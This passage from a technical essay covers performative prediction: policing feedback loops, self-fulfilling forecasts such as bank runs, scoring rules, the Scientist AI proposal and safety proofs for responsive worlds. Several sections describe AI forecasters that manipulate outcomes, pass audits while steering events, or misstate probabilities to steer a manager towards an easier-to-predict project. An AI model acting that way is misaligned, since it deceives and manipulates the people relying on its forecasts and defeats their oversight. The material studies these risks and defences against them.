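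A system can sometimes be identified from data collected under feedback. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derived the exact conditions under which such data are sufficient without an outside signal, for systems with one input and one output. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* extends such conditions to systems with several inputs and outputs, where a sufficiently complex controller can make an outside signal unnecessary. *Identification of processes in closed loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1977) found that the most informative experiment may require feedback. According to *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025), whether a system can be identified also depends on what engineers already know about the system and the controller, and on which inputs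 they can vary.

These results apply to systems whose response to an input stays the same. In a market, changing the buying rule may also change what traders expect, so a and b could differ between the two settings. The city would then have two equations with four unknowns.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Decisions can distort the records even if they don't affect the outcome. The police learn of some crimes only because an officer was there to see them, so a model that directs patrols also determines where officers find crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a simple model of one officer and two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with probability proportional to the number of crimes recorded there so far. Any crime the officer finds goes into the record.

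If both areas have the same crime rate, the model's estimates never converge to equal rates. Each area's long-run share of patrols is random and depends on the initial records. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every long-run split is equally likely. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, all patrols eventually go to the second area.

In a simplified version, patrols start evenly split between the two areas, and each year the police divide them in proportion to the crimes they found the year before. The second area accounts for 52% of the crimes found in the first year, so it receives 52% of the patrols in the second. Officers now find more crime there because the rate is higher and they visit more often, so its share of the crimes found rises to 55%. That share reaches 72% after 10 years and 99% after 50. The forecasts would do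 better and better in a validation test, because hardly any officers are left in the other area to record crimes that contradict them.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. By these estimates, the area with the most recorded crime should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the area with the second most, and 61.0% when paired with a randomly chosen area. In both cases, the simulated police ended up sending all patrols to the top area.

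Reports from residents reduce the error because they don't depend on patrols. If reports and patrol findings count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives long-run shares of about 60% and 66%. These are much closer to the correct figures, but the result relies on residents reporting crime at the same rate everywhere, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

The proposed correction is to discard findings in proportion to how often police visit. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two areas and 10% in the other, the model ignores 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. In simulations, this brought patrols close to the correct shares, including with PredPol, a commercial program that several US cities have used. The correction only required filtering the program's input. But it works only while every area still gets some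 patrols, because an area without patrols produces no records to reweight.

### Judging a model by what it prevents

The hospital, cancer clinic and thermostat examples all raise the question of what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple's sample specification raises it too, because it counts only harm that would not have occurred if the AI had done nothing. Records collected after deployment show only what did happen.

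Accurate forecasts of what would happen without treatment do not by themselves show that a model is useful. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) considers two models that each identify 100 of 200 future cases. If one finds patients whom treatment can help and the other finds patients who are too ill to benefit, the models are equally accurate but have very different value. The number of correctly predicted cases is only an upper limit on how many cases the models' alerts could prevent.

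To show how much the two can differ, Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as objects drifting along a line. An object that travels too far counts as a bad outcome. An alert triggers a push in the opposite direction, which fails if the object is already moving too fast. They first counted correct alerts in data without any pushes, then ran a simulated randomised trial.

| Predicted risk that triggers an alert | Share of alerts that were correct | Bad outcomes correctly predicted | Bad outcomes prevented in the trial |
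|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% | 702 | 606 |
| 40% | 80% | 348 | 74 |
| 60% | 72% | 98 | 0 |
| 80% | 62% | 13 | 27 |

A developer who wanted the most reliable alerts would choose the 40% threshold, which prevented only an eighth as many bad outcomes as the 20% threshold. By the time the risk reached 40%, it was usually too late to act. (The last row exceeds its upper limit because of chance variation between the simulated groups.)

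The direct way to find out what a model prevents is to compare people with and without it. Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Developers can also use this group to refit the model without the bias from treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise caregivers, giving only some of them access to the model, and to compare how their patients fare.

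If the hospital withheld scores from a random tenth of its patients, about 10 of them would be in the high-risk group. If the model works, about three of those would deteriorate who otherwise would not have. After one year, the hospital could estimate the high-risk group's untreated risk with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. It would need several years, or a larger group, to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The city could make a similar comparison by buying in the old way on randomly chosen nights, but this can miss responses that build up over months. Randomised rollouts can address some of these problems.

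Another remedy is to build a model that predicts outcomes under a stated intervention, such as a patient's risk with and without a drug. Ordinary models do this badly. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 65-year-old woman with diabetes and raised blood pressure. An ordinary model puts her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.7% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.3% if she doesn't. The drugs seem harmful, probably because people who take them tend to be at higher risk in other ways.

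One can replace the misleading estimate with the drugs' effect in randomised trials. Jane's estimated risk is then 12.8% with treatment and 17.3% without. But if she starts treatment and returns three months later with lower blood pressure, her estimated risk falls to 11.1%. The model has counted the benefit twice, once for taking the drugs and again for the lower blood pressure they caused.

Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by using a model with two components. The first is an ordinary predictive model, which gives Jane a risk of 16.9% at her first visit. The second adjusts that risk for any later change in her blood pressure, weight or cholesterol, using causal effects from earlier research. If drugs would lower her blood pressure from 140 to 120, the model predicts a risk of 10.7%. When she returns with a reading of 120, the model still starts from the original 140 and again predicts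 10.7%, as long as nothing else has changed.

Sperrin and colleagues fitted and tested the models on the records of four million people in the UK. The average calibration error was 0.1 percentage points with two components, compared with 0.5 points for a single model with fixed causal effects. However, to test predictions for treatments that people had not followed, they had to construct the missing outcomes. They used the same causal effects for this as in the models, so the good calibration is not evidence that those effects are right.

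Another method doesn't borrow these effects. It uses only people who followed a given treatment plan and gives more weight to those who resemble the people who didn't. The two-component model looked miscalibrated by this test, but the test isn't reliable either, because a few people received enormous weights and the method also got the direction of treatment effects wrong. The model also assumes that how a patient lowers a risk factor doesn't matter. A diet and a drug that reduce blood pressure by the same amount must have the same effect through blood pressure, and the modeller has to know about any other effects they have.

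## When those forecast learn of the forecast

Drivers can see a traffic forecast and change their route in response, whereas the hospital's patients never saw their risk scores and the thermostat did not affect the weather. Suppose a bridge jams on 70% of weekday mornings, and a navigation company starts publishing the chance of a jam the evening before. If it announces 70%, many drivers take the tunnel and the bridge jams less often than forecast. If it announces 20%, drivers crowd onto the bridge and it jams more often than forecast. Both forecasts are self-defeating, but one between them could still be correct.

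### Why at least one forecast comes true

The 1954 proofs by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon show why this conclusion is usually wrong. Let r(p) be the chance of a jam after the company has published the forecast p. For the bridge, it might be

r(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p

A forecast of a 70% chance of a jam then leads to jams on 34% of mornings, and a forecast of 20% leads to jams on 74%. But a forecast of 50% leads to jams on 50% of mornings, so it is correct even though every driver has read it.

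Let r(p) be the probability of an event after a forecast of p is published. The gap r(p) − p cannot be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because r(p) always lies between 0 and 1. If r varies continuously with p, the gap must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. This is true however sensibly or strongly people respond. Simon was writing about elections, where a forecast may draw voters to the favourite or to the underdog, and the argument covers both. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts over more than two outcomes.

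The argument proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show which one it is. The company's old records contain only the 70% rate, from mornings when nobody had a forecast to read. The company can get from 70% to 50% by retraining repeatedly, but each round must last enough mornings to measure a new rate.

### When the response jumps

The response to a forecast is discontinuous when people or institutions act on a threshold. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half. Infections always surge without distancing and never surge with it, so any forecast above one half is too high and any other forecast is too low. No published number is correct, as with the road that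 fills up whenever the forecast of congestion is low.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example with worse consequences. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, extra care lowers the actual risk from 90% to 20%. No forecast can match the actual risk for these patients, because the risk is 90% if the forecast is 70% or less and 20% if the forecast is higher. A forecaster that minimises expected squared error will predict exactly 70%, which has an expected error of 0.13, compared with about 0.41 just above the threshold. These patients then don't get the extra care that would save most of them.

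A small jump does less damage. In an example from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to one half, and one point below for higher forecasts, so every forecast is off by one point. The forecaster can make these errors cancel on average by choosing at random between one half and a number slightly above it.

The navigation company could use a similar method even when the jumps are much larger. If every driver avoids the bridge once the forecast passes some threshold, the company can show only some drivers a forecast above that threshold. The chance of a jam then varies smoothly with the share of drivers who see the higher forecast. However, drivers would see different forecasts for the same morning, and the forecasts would be right only on average.

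### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

The bridge has one correct forecast, but a self-fulfilling response can have several. Suppose a newspaper publishes the chance p that a bank will suffer a run, and nervous depositors respond so that the actual chance is

r(p) = 3p² − 2p³

Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all correct. If the newspaper rules out a run, none happens, and if it says a run is certain, the depositors cause one. The 50% forecast is a tipping point, because a forecast of 40% leads to a 35% chance of a run and a forecast of 60% leads to a 65% chance.

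If a forecast probability p is correct, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy will therefore avoid the middle forecast, but it has no reason to prefer the extreme forecast under which the bank survives.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule scores a forecast against the outcome. It is strictly proper if an honest forecast alone gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Squared error and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. Under any such rule, a correct forecast that lies between two other correct forecasts has a worse expected score than at least one of them.

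In the paper's bank-run example, the correct forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows what would happen if a newspaper published each of these, or either of two incorrect forecasts.

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The newspaper is rewarded for accuracy, so it does best by announcing that a run on the bank is certain, which makes the probability of a run almost 95%. It could have published an honest forecast of 10% and left the bank fairly safe, but its error would have been higher.

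The winning forecast is also dishonest, since the newspaper knows that the true figure is 94.6%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for responses drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never correct unless it lies at the edge of the range. Even a weak influence on the outcome can make the best-scoring forecast wrong. Suppose each ten points of forecast move the outcome by two points, and the only correct forecast is 87.5%. Under squared error, the forecast with the best expected score is 100%, and the event then happens 90% of the time. As with the optimal coin model, exaggerating improves the expected score because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

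With two outcomes and squared error, the forecast can miss by up to half the strength of the influence, or ten points in this example. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the actual distribution averaged 0.10, which suggests that such errors are large enough to matter. The responses were artificial, so the simulation doesn't show how often real forecasters face such incentives.

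### Passing every test

Perdomo gives a reason to doubt that even a thorough audit would expose a forecaster that shapes events. The argument uses a strong standard of accuracy called outcome indistinguishability. An auditor chooses a collection of tests, each of which takes the details of a case, the forecast and the outcome, and returns a number. The auditor runs each test on the real outcomes and on artificial ones drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. If every test has nearly the same average on both, the forecaster meets the standard, because the auditor cannot use these tests to tell the artificial outcomes from the real ones.

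Perdomo proves that a forecaster can meet this standard for very rich collections of tests when its forecasts influence the outcomes, even if a small change in the forecast can abruptly change the response. The method chooses each forecast so that the errors the tests could detect cannot build up, whatever the outcome. It then picks at random among the prediction rules from all rounds so far. With n observations, the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

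In the example with the one-point jump, the random choice between one half and a number just above it passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast. Yet its expected squared error is about 0.25, nearly the worst any forecast can have. Announcing 0 would have made the event almost impossible, and announcing 1 would have made it almost certain, with an expected squared error of 0.01 in either case.

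The greater concern for safety is a forecaster with an excellent record. Suppose one newspaper predicts runs on healthy banks and causes them, while another predicts runs on banks that would have failed anyway. Both have perfect records, so an auditor can't tell them apart by comparing forecasts with outcomes. The auditor also needs to know what would have happened after a different forecast, or none.

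An accurate forecaster can steer events towards a goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the chance of a rise, and any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. A forecaster could announce 75% whenever the number is below some target and 25% whenever it is above. The number would drift to the target and stay close to it, and the forecaster would remain perfectly calibrated.

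### Removing the incentive leaves the influence

Most proposed remedies try to remove the forecaster's incentive to influence the world. This is worthwhile because an AI model could acquire one unintentionally. Hudson points out that this might happen if developers select models for their accuracy in use, or if a model searches for the forecast with the highest expected score.

But a forecaster without any such incentive can still cause a bank run. Suppose the newspaper gains nothing from a run and replaces its forecast each month with the rate of runs it has just observed at similar banks. With the first response function, a newspaper that starts at 60% will publish 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and eventually 100%, while one that starts at 40% will end at zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several training methods of this kind, which treat the outcomes as given while adjusting the forecast,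 lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts. They consider such methods probably safer than rewarding accuracy directly, because nothing in the training favours one correct forecast over another. The starting forecast then determines which one training reaches, so a newspaper that starts at 60% will still cause runs.

Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model that includes audits. Oesterheld and colleagues allow for more general responses to the forecast. With two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, they can design a rule under which the forecaster's best forecast is as close to correct as they like. However, the stakes under such a rule vary enormously. A human forecaster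 might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. With three outcomes, no rule can reduce the worst-case error below a level that grows with the forecaster's influence.

Even where this works, the forecaster still prefers either the highest or the lowest of the correct forecasts. A designer could choose a rule that makes the forecaster prefer the forecast of no bank run. That would protect the bank, but only because the designer had decided which outcome was good and rewarded the forecaster for bringing it about.

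### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Another approach is to forecast the outcome for each possible reaction. In the epidemic, the forecaster can say that infections will surge without distancing and stay low with it. Both statements remain correct whatever officials decide. Climate scientists do this when they forecast temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

Boeken and colleagues show that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the reaction it is conditional on, and no hidden factor affects both the reaction and the outcome. If we know only which variables can influence which, no weaker condition guarantees that a correct forecast exists. The intensive care unit could meet this condition, since the forecast affects patients only through the extra care. For the bank, the reaction is the withdrawals themselves, so the forecast would be "if depositors withdraw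 their money, there will be a run", which is correct but doesn't help anyone predict whether depositors will withdraw.

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie, because the forecaster can influence which action someone chooses. Hudson explains this with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A manager can start one of two projects, which succeed with probabilities of 50% and 25%. The manager pays the forecaster by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster is honest, the manager picks the better project and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the better project has only a 20% chance, the manager picks the other one and the expected score rises to −0.56, because the weaker project's outcome is easier to predict. The manager will never discover the lie, because the better project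 never starts.

Hudson's solution is to hire two forecasters and pay each one its own score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards a predictable project, because that raises both scores equally. The manager also judges each project by the more favourable of its two forecasts. Suppose both forecasters claim 20% for the better project, so each expects a net score of zero. If one of them switches to the true 50%, the manager chooses that project. The honest forecaster's expected score is −0.69 before subtraction and the other's is −0.92, so telling the truth earns a net gain of 0.22. Hudson proves that the manager chooses the best action in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of competition guarantees that result, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

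Hudson also trained neural networks in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without competition, the networks became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulative behaviour that a network had already learned.

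The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If the two are copies of one model, they may share an error, and neither is penalized for it because each is rewarded relative to the other. The experiments included slightly different predictions from the same network, but this is mild disagreement. Forecasters also have less incentive to be honest about actions the manager doesn't take, unless the manager sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions.

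Competition between forecasters does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts when the people being forecast read them. Suppose two newspapers compete in this way and depositors act on the average of their forecasts, with the first response function. If both newspapers announce that a run is certain, they cause one, even though they have no incentive to do so. Both score zero, and neither can gain by announcing anything else.

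### Forecasting a world without the forecast

A forecaster can also predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this idea as typical of earlier work on AI systems that only answer questions. One way to train such a forecaster is to withhold a random share of its forecasts and score only the withheld ones. The published forecasts then don't affect its score, so it gains nothing by influencing readers.

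For the bridge, the answer to this question is 70%, which is correct for a morning without a forecast. Once drivers read the forecast, however, the bridge jams on only 34% of mornings. Such a forecast is useful to the hospital in the previous section, which wanted to know a patient's risk without treatment. It is much less useful for deciding whether to grant a system a licence to act, because the licence concerns what happens when the system is operating.

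Withholding forecasts also yields little data, as with the hospital's randomly chosen group without scores. Regular users may still follow habits they formed from earlier forecasts.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The research organisation LawZero is developing the Scientist AI, which would predict the effects of its own forecasts without choosing forecasts for those effects. Bengio and colleagues propose to train a predictor on a fixed dataset to approximate the probabilities that follow from those data and a broad prior. No part of the training may reward or select a predictor for the effects of its published answers. This rules out the common practice of keeping whichever version performs best after deployment.

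The predictor still has to model its own influence. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that training would include questions of the form "What would the probability of this event be if you were to output q?" For the bank, the answers for every q make up the response function r. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then searches for values of q that remain correct after publication and selects among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, it can choose a forecast that makes the gap between q and r(q) as small as possible.

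This handles the bank better than a reward for accuracy does. The scaffold would find the forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1, and its designers could instruct it to prefer the one with the lowest risk of harm. It can also withhold a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much compared with staying silent. (Bengio and colleagues assume here that silence is the safe option, which may not hold for a storm warning.)

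However, choosing the safest correct forecast is a deliberate use of influence. Fornasiere and colleagues mention the alternative of ignoring the consequences and choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. For the bank, that forecast is 0.5, which gives it an even chance of a run. When forecasts affect events, even a neutral one has an effect, so someone has to decide which effects are acceptable. The proposal's advantage is that this decision would appear in code that others can inspect, instead of emerging unseen from training.

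The proposal is at an early stage. The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the share of dangerous predictors among random ones with a similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that this product is small, but nobody can calculate either quantity directly in practice. They also leave open whether the guarantee holds when several such predictors interact, as the newspapers do.

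The consequences of forecasts can eventually enter the training data, even when the training signal excludes them. Bengio and colleagues allow later training to include what happened after earlier forecasts. If the first version's forecasts caused bank runs, the second version will learn from data that contains more bank runs. It can account for the increase only if it correctly attributes the extra runs to the forecasts.

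The outcome therefore depends on the response function, and Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating "what if you output q" questions accurately is an open problem. Past data may include no bank for which a widely trusted AI system published forecasts. Bengio and colleagues also assume that future events will arise from mechanisms that already operated in the past. This is reasonable for physics, but Lucas's firms and households changed their behaviour when the policy changed. Even a disinterested predictor could misjudge how depositors will respond and publish a forecast that starts a run. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by a lack of data from their safety argument.

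## What a safety proof covers when the world responds to the policy

A forecaster who wants to avoid starting a bank run has to know how depositors will respond to each possible forecast. Similarly, a verifier has to know how the world will respond to each policy. If traders behave differently once the city's electricity buyer enters the market, a proof that the buyer is safe in the modelled market is still correct, but it doesn't cover the changed market.

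### Fixed and responsive rules

Proofs of this kind often treat the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and a transition rule P gives the probability of every possible next state. For the city, the state might include the hour, the batteries' charge and the generators' latest offers. The verifier computes the total probability of all sequences of events that break the specification.

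In a responsive world, the transition rule depends on the deployed policy π, so we write it as P(π). The city's engineers fitted their model to P(π₀), where π₀ is the old supplier's steady buying. The verifier then proves that a new policy π is safe under P(π₀), but the licence to act requires safety under P(π).

The two rules can differ even if the model is right about isolated purchases, because under P(π) traders have learned to expect the buyer.

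### What a small error in the rules costs

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Suppose that this distance between the modelled and real distributions of the next state is at most η for every state and action.

Imagine running the modelled market and the real one side by side from the same state, with the same policy. A standard construction called a coupling lets them share as much of their randomness as possible. While they are in the same state, they then move to different states with probability at most η per step. Over H steps, the chance that they ever separate is at most H·η. If they never separate, either both break the specification or neither does. Therefore

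P(violation in reality) ≤ P(violation in the model) + H·η

Suppose the verifier has proved a bound of 0.0001 for 1,000 hourly steps, about six weeks, and η is 0.00001. The bound for the real market is then 0.0001 + 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.0101, about a hundred times weaker than the proved bound. To keep the market bound at 0.0002, η would have to be one in ten million.

The bound can't be much improved without further assumptions. If the traders' response adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each hour of a price spike that uses up the whole budget, the real risk is almost exactly 1%.

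Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar calculation for a model that is wrong with a fixed probability per step. But when the world responds to the policy, η depends on the policy, and engineers cannot reduce it by fitting the old market more closely. Searching for a policy that passes verification may even increase η. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A search through thousands of buying rules could pick the one whose effect on traders the model most underestimates.

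Total variation limits the change in the probability of every event, so this bound works for specifications with a sharp threshold, where the earlier bound on performative error did not. But it is very loose, because it treats every departure from the model as a violation. Suppose hourly prices vary around the model's prediction with a standard deviation of £10 per megawatt-hour, and traders raise the average by a penny. This would barely affect the city's budget, but η is then about 0.0004, and over 1,000 hours the bound allows 40 percentage points of extra risk. A useful proof therefore needs more information about the response than its size.

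### Why verifying again may not help

We call a certificate self-consistent if it proves that π is safe under P(π), the rules that π brings about. The old supplier's buying policy may already have such a certificate, because the engineers have records of the market it produced. It is harder to find one for a policy that improves on the old one.

The requirement differs from performative stability, which means that a policy is the best one available in the world it produces. A stable policy can still be unsafe in that world. A self-consistent certificate shows that the policy is safe there, though another policy might get a higher reward.

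The obvious way to look for such a certificate is to verify a policy, deploy it, refit the world model to the new data and verify again. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) describes an agent that refits its world model this way, but leaves open whether the process converges, deferring that question to future work.

It need not converge, as in this example adapted from Mandal (2026), *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*. On each of ten nights, the city relies on either generator A or generator B for emergency power. One always delivers, while the other fails on 1% of the nights when the city relies on it, causing a blackout. The generator that the city's policy favours is always the unreliable one, because its owner feels sure of the contract and sells the same reserve twice.

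| Policy | Ten-night risk if A is unreliable | Ten-night risk if B is unreliable | Risk once the owners respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 9.6% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Always B | 0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Toss a coin each night | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Suppose the specification allows a 5% risk, the old records show that A is reliable, and the engineers always deploy the policy with the lowest modelled risk. They deploy "always A" with a certificate that puts the risk at zero, and A becomes unreliable. They refit the model and deploy "always B", B becomes unreliable, and after the next refit they return to A. Every certificate is correct about the previous market, but the city's actual risk is 9.6% in every round. The engineers never deploy the coin toss, which would meet the specification, because no refitted model gives it the lowest risk.

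If the specification allows only a 1% risk, no policy can meet it. Relying less on one generator means relying more on the other, and the coin toss already gives the lowest possible risk after the owners respond. More rounds of verification therefore cannot produce a self-consistent certificate.

Farina and Perdomo avoided such cycles in prediction by choosing at random among several models. Mandal used the original version of the example to show that this remedy can fail for sequences of actions. In that example, for any mixture of policies the developer draws from, some other policy would have done better by at least a fixed amount in the worlds the mixture produces. Mandal also proved that a weaker kind of stability is always achievable, but its definition compares alternatives only in the states that the deployed policies visit, so a policy that leads to other states could still be much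 better.

### What retraining can guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that earn a high total reward. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended performative prediction to this setting by letting both the rewards and the transition rules depend on the deployed policy. A change in the transition rules also changes the range of results that any policy can achieve, which makes retraining harder to analyse than in prediction.

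A stable policy can again be worse than an optimal one. In a version of their simplest example, a system repeatedly chooses between two actions. If it takes the first with probability θ, that action gives a reward of 0.5 − 0.2θ and the other gives 0.5 + 0.2θ. The second action gives the higher reward whenever θ is above zero, so retraining leads the system to take it every time. The reward is then 0.5, whereas taking the first action a quarter of the time would average 0.525.

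The main theorem assumes that rewards and transition rules change smoothly with how often the policy takes each action in each state. Mandal and colleagues also subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is smallest for policies that spread their visits evenly over states and actions. If it has enough weight relative to how strongly the world responds to the policy, retraining converges to a policy that is stable for the penalised reward.

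The weight the theorem requires can be very large. Consider a world with ten states and four actions, where each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and counts 10% less than the step before, so the total reward is at most 10. Suppose rewards don't respond to the policy and the sensitivity of the transition rules is only 0.00001. By the theorem's formula, the weight must exceed about 1,900, and the penalty for every policy is then more than 2,300. Retraining would converge, but to a policy that mostly spreads its visits evenly and is barely influenced by the reward.

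In simulations by Mandal and colleagues, retraining converged with much smaller penalties. Two players steer a token across a grid towards a goal and lose points for entering dangerous squares. The first player proposes each move and retrains repeatedly. The second can override the move but loses points for doing so, and its reactions represent the world's response to the first player's policy. With a penalty weight of 1, retraining converged if the second player's choices shifted gradually with the first player's policy, but not if they switched abruptly.

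*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) proved convergence for worlds with very many states, if a limited number of features describe those states. A market model would need this extension to many states, but the proof still assumes that the world responds smoothly to changes in the policy.

None of these results involves a safety specification. A developer could subtract from the reward for every violation, but the policy with the highest reward might still break the specification more often than the licence allows.

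### When the world has a memory

Markets also take time to respond. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) adds slow reactions to performative prediction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) does the same for policies, so the rules in each round depend partly on those of the round before. It assumes that the influence of earlier rounds fades. If a developer keeps deploying the same policy in two copies of the world with different histories, the copies become more alike every round and approach the same limiting rules.

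Rank and colleagues compared three ways to retrain. The developer can retrain after every round, wait several rounds and use only the latest data (a method taken from Brown and colleagues), or wait and combine data from all those rounds, with more from the recent ones. They proved that all three methods converge under suitable conditions, and that waiting can reduce the number of retrainings. In a version of the grid simulation, the combined method settled fastest. However, they measured the distance to the policies at the end of the same run, which shows how quickly a method settles but not whether it has reached a stable policy. Each run lasted about 12,000 deployments, which would take the city about 33 years at one deployment a day.

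Memory creates a further problem for a safety proof, because even if the engineers prove π safe under its limiting rules, the market starts out under the old ones. Suppose the total variation gap between the current and limiting rules starts at 0.001 per hour and shrinks by a tenth each day. The extra risk could be as high as the sum of all the hourly gaps, which is 24 × 0.001 × 10 = 0.24.

The city could also be safe in both the old market and the eventual one, but unsafe during the transition. The buyer might make an evening power station unprofitable within weeks by moving demand to the night, while the batteries that replace it take a year to build. A self-consistent certificate for a world with memory therefore has to cover the whole transition, including the effects of any policies the city tried before.

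### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gave the first method that provably reaches a performatively optimal policy without the number of trials growing impossibly fast as the required precision increases. The method makes small random changes to the current policy, measures how well each variant does in the world it produces, and moves in the direction that seems to help. The proof assumes that the world responds smoothly and that every policy visits all states often enough. The method also adds a bonus for random behaviour, which the proof requires to be large relative to the world's response.

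The method was tested in a simulated world with five states and four actions, where an action's reward equals the probability with which the policy chooses it. A policy that picks all four actions equally often earns 0.25 per step, while one that always picks the same action earns 1. Repeated retraining that started from equal probabilities never changed the policy, because all four actions look equally good in the world that policy produces. The new method found much better policies.

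It needed 401 rounds with 2,000 policy variants each, or 802,000 evaluations. A computer can calculate these from the known rules of a simulation, but in a real market each evaluation would require a deployment, which at one a day would take about 2,200 years in total. Every variant would also need approval to act before anyone could measure its effects. A safety margin around the current policy might cover variants that differ from it only slightly, but engineers would need an upper limit on how strongly the market responds to calculate that margin.

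### Proving safety for a set of responses

Dalrymple and colleagues' approach avoids repeated refitting. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable, so their world model can give each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove that the specification holds for every one of them. If the set contains the behaviour the policy provokes, the certificate is self-consistent, even though nobody knows in advance what that behaviour will be.

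This solves the problem with the two generators. If the set allows either generator to be unreliable, "always A" and "always B" each have a worst-case risk of 9.6%, so the verifier rejects both. It accepts the coin toss, which has a worst-case risk of 4.9%.

The set must also specify what people can observe. If the owners learn the result of each night's coin toss before deciding whether to sell the reserve twice, the chosen generator is unreliable every night. The risk returns to 9.6%, and the coin toss fails too.

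A wider set makes the proof more robust but allows the policy to do less. Suppose the city may spend at most £18,000 on its 3 a.m. purchase. The price is £40 plus £0.05 for every megawatt the city buys, and traders who expect the purchase may add more.

| Most that traders might add per megawatt-hour | Largest purchase the verifier can approve |
|---|---|
| £5 | 300 megawatts |
| £10 | 281 megawatts |
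| £20 | 248 megawatts |

A set can also be so wide that no useful policy passes verification. If a pedestrian may step into the road however close the car is, no verifier can prove that a moving car will never hit anyone. Specifications that hold in every possible world rank highest in Dalrymple and colleagues' ordering and need no world model, but they would be of little use for buying electricity.

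The H·η bound also covers a set of responses, namely every transition rule within η of the modelled one. Mandal similarly assumes that the rules may change abruptly but stay within a fixed distance of some reference. Learning then leads to a nearly stable mixture of policies, with a remaining error that depends on this distance. Mandal also proves that with limited data, no learning method can avoid such an error entirely.

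The limits of the set are a claim about how people respond, so they need their own evidence. The old price records give no reason to prefer a limit of £10 to one of £5 or £20. If traders add £12, a certificate for increases of up to £10 is still valid but does not apply, and the approved purchase of 281 megawatts costs more than £18,000. A wider set is more cautious, but without evidence about responses its limits are still a guess.

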